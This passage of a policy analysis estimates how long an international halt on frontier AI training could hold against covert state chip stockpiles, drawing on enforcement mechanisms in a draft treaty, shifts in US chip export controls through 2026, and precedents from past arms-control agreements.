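| Imposed on a country without a chip industry, high | 20,000 | 1.5-fold | 8 years | 16 years |

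For the hidden stocks, the low and high joint cases use the top and bottom of the range that the AI Futures Project considers plausible for Chinese diversion, scaled to today's 43 million H100-equivalents. The middle case uses a stock close to 0.25 percent of world capacity, the share that the covert project has in AI 2040. The two stocks for China come from estimates by ChinaTalk and Epoch AI. The 20,000 chips in the last row are an assumption about a country that bought some hardware before the halt but can't make its own.

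In the middle joint case, inspectors have little more than three years before a covert project could pass the pre-halt frontier. That is much less than the decades some advocates of a halt want. But the project would then need almost eight more years to make as much progress as companies now make in one year. In the high case, the project never makes that much progress, because its chips wear out almost as fast as its methods improve.

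The middle case also requires the project to stay hidden for 11 years. If inspectors, informants and spies had a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have a 70 percent chance of lasting long enough to pass the frontier, but less than a one in three chance of lasting all 11 years. The 10 percent is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true rate. A state that hid its chips in several military sites could be harder to catch.

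A halt imposed on China would barely hold. The real delay would probably be longer than the table shows, because Chinese companies trail American ones by several months, Huawei's software is immature, and many of the chips are busy serving customers. Even if these problems tripled the time, China could still pass the frontier within a year. An imposed halt could last for years only if the target country had few chips and couldn't make more, or if the enforcing countries disabled the chips China already has.

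### Published estimates

The AI Futures Project's estimate is the most detailed. *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports it as "north of a decade" for a covert project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing capacity. This is the time until the covert project's AI could improve itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, so it is closer to the last column of the table than to holding time. In AI 2040, the halt begins when companies are about a year from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). One reader calculated that the scenario's covert project reaches superintelligence around 2044, 14 years after the halt begins, and asked why a year of work should take so long. The AI Futures Project replied that the reason was the 200-fold gap in computing power.

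The 11 years in the middle case agree fairly well with this, but the agreement is weak support because both calculations assume that a covert project with few chips would progress slowly. The published figures also leave some doubt about how much chips matter. AI 2040 gives its covert project 0.25 percent of the world's capacity, a sixth of the share in Astral Codex Ten's summary, but the stated delay is over a decade in both.

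Another participant in the discussion thought heavy restrictions on chips could provide a delay of 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if researchers could keep improving algorithms. That is possible if progress depends mostly on large experiments. It would also require that very few chips stay hidden from inspectors, because in the table a project with 600,000 chips gains a large lead within three years even at the historical rate of improvement.

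Scher and colleagues at MIRI use "potentially decades" to describe how long the world might need to make advanced AI safe, though the phrase is sometimes mistaken for a forecast of how long the halt would hold. They hope the agreement would last that long but acknowledge that it may not, since secret state projects or countries outside the agreement could cause it to fail. They also say it is hard to predict how well the controls would work.

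Critics who expect the halt to fail sooner mostly doubt that governments can slow algorithmic progress. One reader of AI 2040 thought researchers would probably find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware unless governments stopped them from sharing their results. Another described regulators overwhelmed by disputes about minor training techniques and doubted that they could slow progress by more than half. At half the historical pace, algorithms would still improve about 1.7-fold a year, which would shorten the middle case from 11 years to under nine.

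The agreement could also collapse before a covert project succeeds, a risk that none of the six cases includes. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the scenario's own estimate of a 48 percent chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### Davidson's objection to running chips under a deal

If an agreement collapses, the chips in declared data centers become available to whoever controls them. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, argues that this could make a deal more dangerous than no deal. He is criticizing the plan in AI 2040, which holds back software while chips increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

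Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power would make such an explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster, and progress that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and the same progress could take less than a day. Companies could also immediately start using algorithms that had been published but forbidden under the deal.

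He thinks this could make the pause unstable, because a government that believed its rival could build superintelligence in a week would be tempted to act first.

The AI Futures Project's main answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China would each keep their data centers within easy reach of the other's weapons, and each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending them permission to run. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the data centers within days. He doubts even more that they would choose to, because the country that retaliated would also lose its own chips and much of its economy.

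His alternative is to freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but would find it very hard to give up chips they had already built. He accepts two serious drawbacks: software secrets leak more easily to covert projects, and companies with few chips may turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. He is unsure which approach is safer overall, but would start by limiting hardware.

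The objection applies less to a halt that stops chip production. If the chip stock shrank by 6 percent a year, just over half of it would remain after ten years. By the ratio Davidson uses, an intelligence explosion would then be about a third slower than at the start, if nobody had improved the algorithms. But if factories kept making chips for declared data centers at Nvidia's 2026 rate, and none wore out, the stock after ten years would be more than six times its original size and an explosion would be 3.6 times faster. This is a good reason to stop production even if inspectors could track every chip.

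Some readers of AI 2040 would go further and destroy the factories, the lithography machines and many of the existing chips. One of them estimated that the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced models again, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as the group's own plan or better, but that it would make a covert project more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive if nobody else had any, but it would give its owner little advantage if everyone else had billions of dollars' worth of legal chips.

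### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle case for a joint halt.

| Change to the middle case | Years to pass the frontier | Years to get 15 times beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.4 | 11 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 2.2 | 5 |
| Algorithms improve 1.1-fold a year | 4.4 | 62 |
| 600,000 hidden chips | 1.4 | 6 |
| 40,000 hidden chips | 6.1 | 14 |
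| Half the chips fail within five years | 4.0 | 14 |

The number of hidden chips has the largest effect on when the project could pass the frontier. Algorithms have had little time to improve by then, so the result depends mainly on how much computing the project can do in the first few years. Carefully counting chips before the halt begins is the best way to protect the halt during those years.

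Over a longer period, the rate of algorithmic progress matters far more than any other input, but it also has the least evidence behind it. The date when the project gets well ahead shifts by more than half a century when this rate varies within a plausible range, compared with eight years when the number of chips changes fifteenfold.

The long-run figure matters more, because a state project that already has a frontier model's weights starts at the frontier. Training a model with 15 times as much computation would still take the project nearly as long as it would without those weights, which would save only about a fifteenth of the computation. A halt meant to last a decade or more therefore depends on slowing research, which is much harder for inspectors to check than the number of chips.

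## Responding to violations and keeping the controls in force

The estimates of holding time assume that nobody stops a covert project. Detecting one prolongs a halt only if another government then shuts it down, or if fear of that response keeps it from starting. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what should follow detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also leaves enforcement out, but proposes that verification and enforcement together should make cheating orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long.

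### When the risk of getting caught is enough

The deterrence condition that Parshall applied to small sites comes from comparing cheating with complying. If G is the gain from a secret model, P the penalty and p the chance of getting caught, cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × P, which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + P).

Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from a secret model but would lose $2 billion in fines and confiscated chips if inspectors found it. A chance of detection above 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 33 percent, should deter the company. A government hoping for a lasting military lead might value success at 100 times any penalty other countries could impose. To deter that government, inspectors would have to catch about 99 percent of such projects (100 ÷ 101).

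The formula assumes that every detection leads to the penalty and comes early enough to deny the violator its gain. If other governments respond only sometimes, the required chance of detection is the threshold divided by the chance that they respond.

| Gain compared with the penalty | Detection needed if a response is certain | Detection needed if half of detections bring a response |
|---|---|---|
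| Half as large | 33% | 67% |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| 19 times | 95% | Impossible |
| 100 times | 99% | Impossible |

The middle estimate is that a project would take 3.4 years to pass the frontier. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of discovering a project each year, as in the earlier illustration, they would catch slightly too few projects in that time to deter the company in the example. To catch 99 percent of projects over the 11 years a project needs to get well ahead, inspectors would need a 34 percent chance of discovering it each year.

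The chance of detecting a violation also depends on the weakest check. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater picks the route inspectors are least likely to notice, so better cameras in declared data centers do little if hiding an undeclared one is easier.

Governments can also reduce what a country gains by breaking the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assesses an agreement's stability by how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning the AI race. A careful chip count lowers that gain because it leaves a covert project with less hardware. A belief that the forbidden AI would endanger whoever built it also lowers the gain.

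In Gan's illustrative model, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once a country has less than about seven months to respond to a secret advance. If computing capacity keeps growing, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

### From a complaint to the use of force

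Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects cheating first asks for an explanation. The other side must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government can request a challenge inspection. Once the executive council approves, the host has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from other countries may search people and vehicles leaving it. An inspection could begin about a week after the government first asks for an explanation.

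However, the council must approve challenge inspections by consensus. Read literally, this rule lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, requires only a single member's demand. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Twenty would be enough to follow up the best leads, but finding small sites by random inspection would take hundreds or thousands of inspections, which would need a separate legal right.

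If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Governments could scale the loss of hardware to the offense, so that a country caught hiding 100,000 chips would have to surrender several times as many from its declared sites. A cutoff of new chips and spare parts would work more slowly, because the hidden chips would keep running. Sanctions would be slower still, and a government close to finishing a model might wait them out.

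The draft's last resort is "protective actions": cyberattacks on a project, seizure of its chips, or military strikes on its data centers. A government that takes such action must publish its reasons, name the targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a regime.

False alarms make every step after an inspection risky. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Suppose one in 100 suspicious sites hides a project, and a test catches 95 percent of real projects but also flags 5 percent of innocent sites. Five out of six sites that fail the test would then be innocent. If a site also failed a second, independent test, the chance that it was guilty would rise to 78 percent, and failing a third would raise it to 99 percent. Governments should therefore want someone inside the building before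 they take any severe measure.

Force also works only against some countries. Scher and colleagues cite the 2010 Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The draft asks its members not to treat measured protective actions as provocations or retaliate against them, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing complying after a strike on its own soil.

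Gan's model uses a more believable response to a violation, in which the other country restarts its own AI development. This may be the most credible penalty the two largest powers can threaten each other with. It could deter cheating if both sides fear a race, but carrying it out would end the halt.

### Countries that stay outside

Countries that never join pose the same problem. MIRI argues that a coalition can restrain them if it includes the United States, China and the countries that control the chip supply chain. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. They also could not secretly train on rented chips, because inspectors would monitor the coalition's data centers. The chips outsiders already had would gradually fail.

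MIRI also wants member countries to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved to a non-member country to continue such work would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get supervised access to computing and help with monitoring costs, while those that refused would face import bans on their AI services. If one of those countries came close to building a dangerous model, the coalition could resort to sanctions, sabotage or seizure.

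This argument is fairly convincing for a country with few chips. In the earlier calculation, a country with 20,000 chips and no chip industry needed eight years to pass the frontier. The argument is much less convincing for China, which could pass the frontier within months, and MIRI itself calls it vital that countries with very large chip stocks join.

MIRI acknowledges other objections. Monitoring would cost small members a lot relative to their economies. Companies would lobby against joining if foreign competitors could ignore the rules. A few leading researchers could greatly help an outside project by joining it, and algorithms developed outside the coalition would reduce the number of chips it needs. MIRI replies that a country with little computing power would need many years of research to make up for the shortage. The time needed depends on how fast research continues. If algorithms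 kept improving threefold a year, the country with 20,000 chips would need less than four years instead of eight.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how a coalition can respond to countries outside it. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences weren't enough to stop it. The example supports the claim that a coalition can punish defiance, but not that it can prevent defiance.

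The draft requires members that leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to remove or disable their large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues say this is stricter than what they readily found in earlier treaties. A government that had decided to race ahead on AI would presumably refuse, and the other members would again have to choose between sanctions and force.

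### Four years of changing American chip controls

A coalition would also have to keep its controls in place for years. The United States has already changed its chip export controls many times. It first restricted exports of advanced chips to China on October 7, 2022, to slow Chinese military and AI development. Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap.

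In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which extended licensing to most of the world but gave easier access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it considered burdensome for companies and insulting to friendly countries placed in a lower tier. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still described a policy of not enforcing it. Even during the pause, exporters needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in any country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

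Trade talks drove the next changes. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In September 2025 his department extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, then suspended the new rule for a year after a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025).

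The December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China loosened the controls the most. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had lobbied for access to China, and the US government would collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips. Supporters also hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Tang and Tran found no sign that the policy was slowing China's effort to replace that hardware. They thought it was unclear whether the US government wanted to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or only influence how it developed.

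Few of the H200 chips reached China, mainly because Beijing was limiting imports to protect its own chip industry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

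A scandal then pushed policy the other way. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed. Within days, the Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* calling the rule "long-awaited" and a sign of the scandal's influence on policy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

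Nvidia announced the next day that it would stop selling H200s in China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the start of December 2026, the ban on the best chips remains in force and the rules on rented computing have tightened. Licensed H200 sales have stopped because Nvidia withdrew, a decision it could reverse.

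The core chip ban has survived four years and a change of president, but the government has repeatedly traded away the limits on weaker chips. A halt couldn't work that way, because nobody could recall the chips once they were sold. The ban on EUV machines has been steadier, probably because it covers one company's product across a whole country, which leaves little room to negotiate individual sales.

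### How long comparable agreements lasted

Formal agreements between rivals have often lasted longer than the American rules on particular chips. The table counts from when each took effect.

| Agreement | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923 to 1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice that it would leave |
| CoCom | 1949 to 1994 | About 44 | Members dissolved it after the Cold War |
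| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 to 2002 | 30 | United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988 to 2019 | 31 | United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994 to 2009 | 15 | Expired |
| New START | 2011 to 2026 | 15 | Expired, three years after Russia suspended it |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 to 2018 | 2 | United States withdrew |

Astral Codex Ten uses the START treaties and the Iran deal to argue that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before it collapses. The wider record of agreements between rivals supports roughly that range. In the middle case for a joint halt, a covert project needs 11 years to get well ahead, and all but one of these agreements lasted longer. But the record is biased toward success because it leaves out agreements that rivals tried and failed to conclude.

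These agreements also required less of their members. The nuclear treaties left both sides with enough weapons to deter each other, while a halt would stop the most valuable work of some of the world's largest companies. CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls, is closer to the coalition MIRI describes. It lasted as long as it did partly because its members had a common enemy and the United States protected most of them. CoCom's members restricted sales to the Soviet bloc but not their own research.

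The Iran deal is the most worrying precedent. One American president made it without Senate ratification, and the next abandoned it while international inspectors still reported that Iran was complying. Ratification would give a halt somewhat more protection, but American presidents also withdrew from two ratified treaties in the table.

The end of the INF Treaty shows how slowly governments can respond to cheating. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and withdrew five years later, in 2019. A covert AI project could pass the frontier in less time than that, in under four years in the middle case.

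AI 2040 estimates a 48 percent chance that its deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which works out to about 6 percent a year. At that rate, a halt would have an 80 percent chance of surviving politically for 3.4 years and about an even chance of surviving for 11. Political collapse would then be about as great a threat to a long halt as a covert project.

### Pressures to end a halt and reasons to keep it

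A halt would face financial pressure from the first day. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the November rule alone could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, although Nvidia expects demand elsewhere to make up for it. If a halt stopped chip production, Nvidia could not make up the loss by selling elsewhere. Letting existing data centers serve approved models would protect some of the investment in them and give their owners a reason to accept inspections.

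Pressure to end the halt would also grow over time as people went without the benefits of better AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that a long delay leaves the world exposed to dangers AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. If the halt worked, voters would see fewer frightening new systems, and so have fewer reminders of why they had accepted the sacrifice. A new government could then present ending the halt as an easy way to raise growth.

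Rivalry between the United States and China might end a halt early. Both countries have used export controls as bargaining tools, and a halt would be vulnerable if either could suspend inspections in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. The MIRI draft agreement partly guards against gradual weakening by requiring every council member to approve amendments, but it can't stop a government from leaving.

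Visible incidents push governments to act. The Megaspeed affair led officials to issue, within days, a rule they had delayed for months, and an AI system that caused serious harm would presumably move governments further. The effect may fade, so negotiators would need a treaty ready before such an incident.

The US and China show some signs of shared fear about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they then agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. The two governments are evidently willing to talk about the danger while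 they compete, but neither has accepted a limit on its own training.

Mutual inspection could help a halt survive by giving each side evidence to answer its own hardliners, who will say the other side is cheating. New START lost this evidence when its on-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They never resumed, and Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. Inspections would be less likely to lapse through neglect if the inspectors lived near the data centers. A government that wanted them gone would have to expel them, which would warn the other side weeks or months before the chips could finish training a forbidden model.
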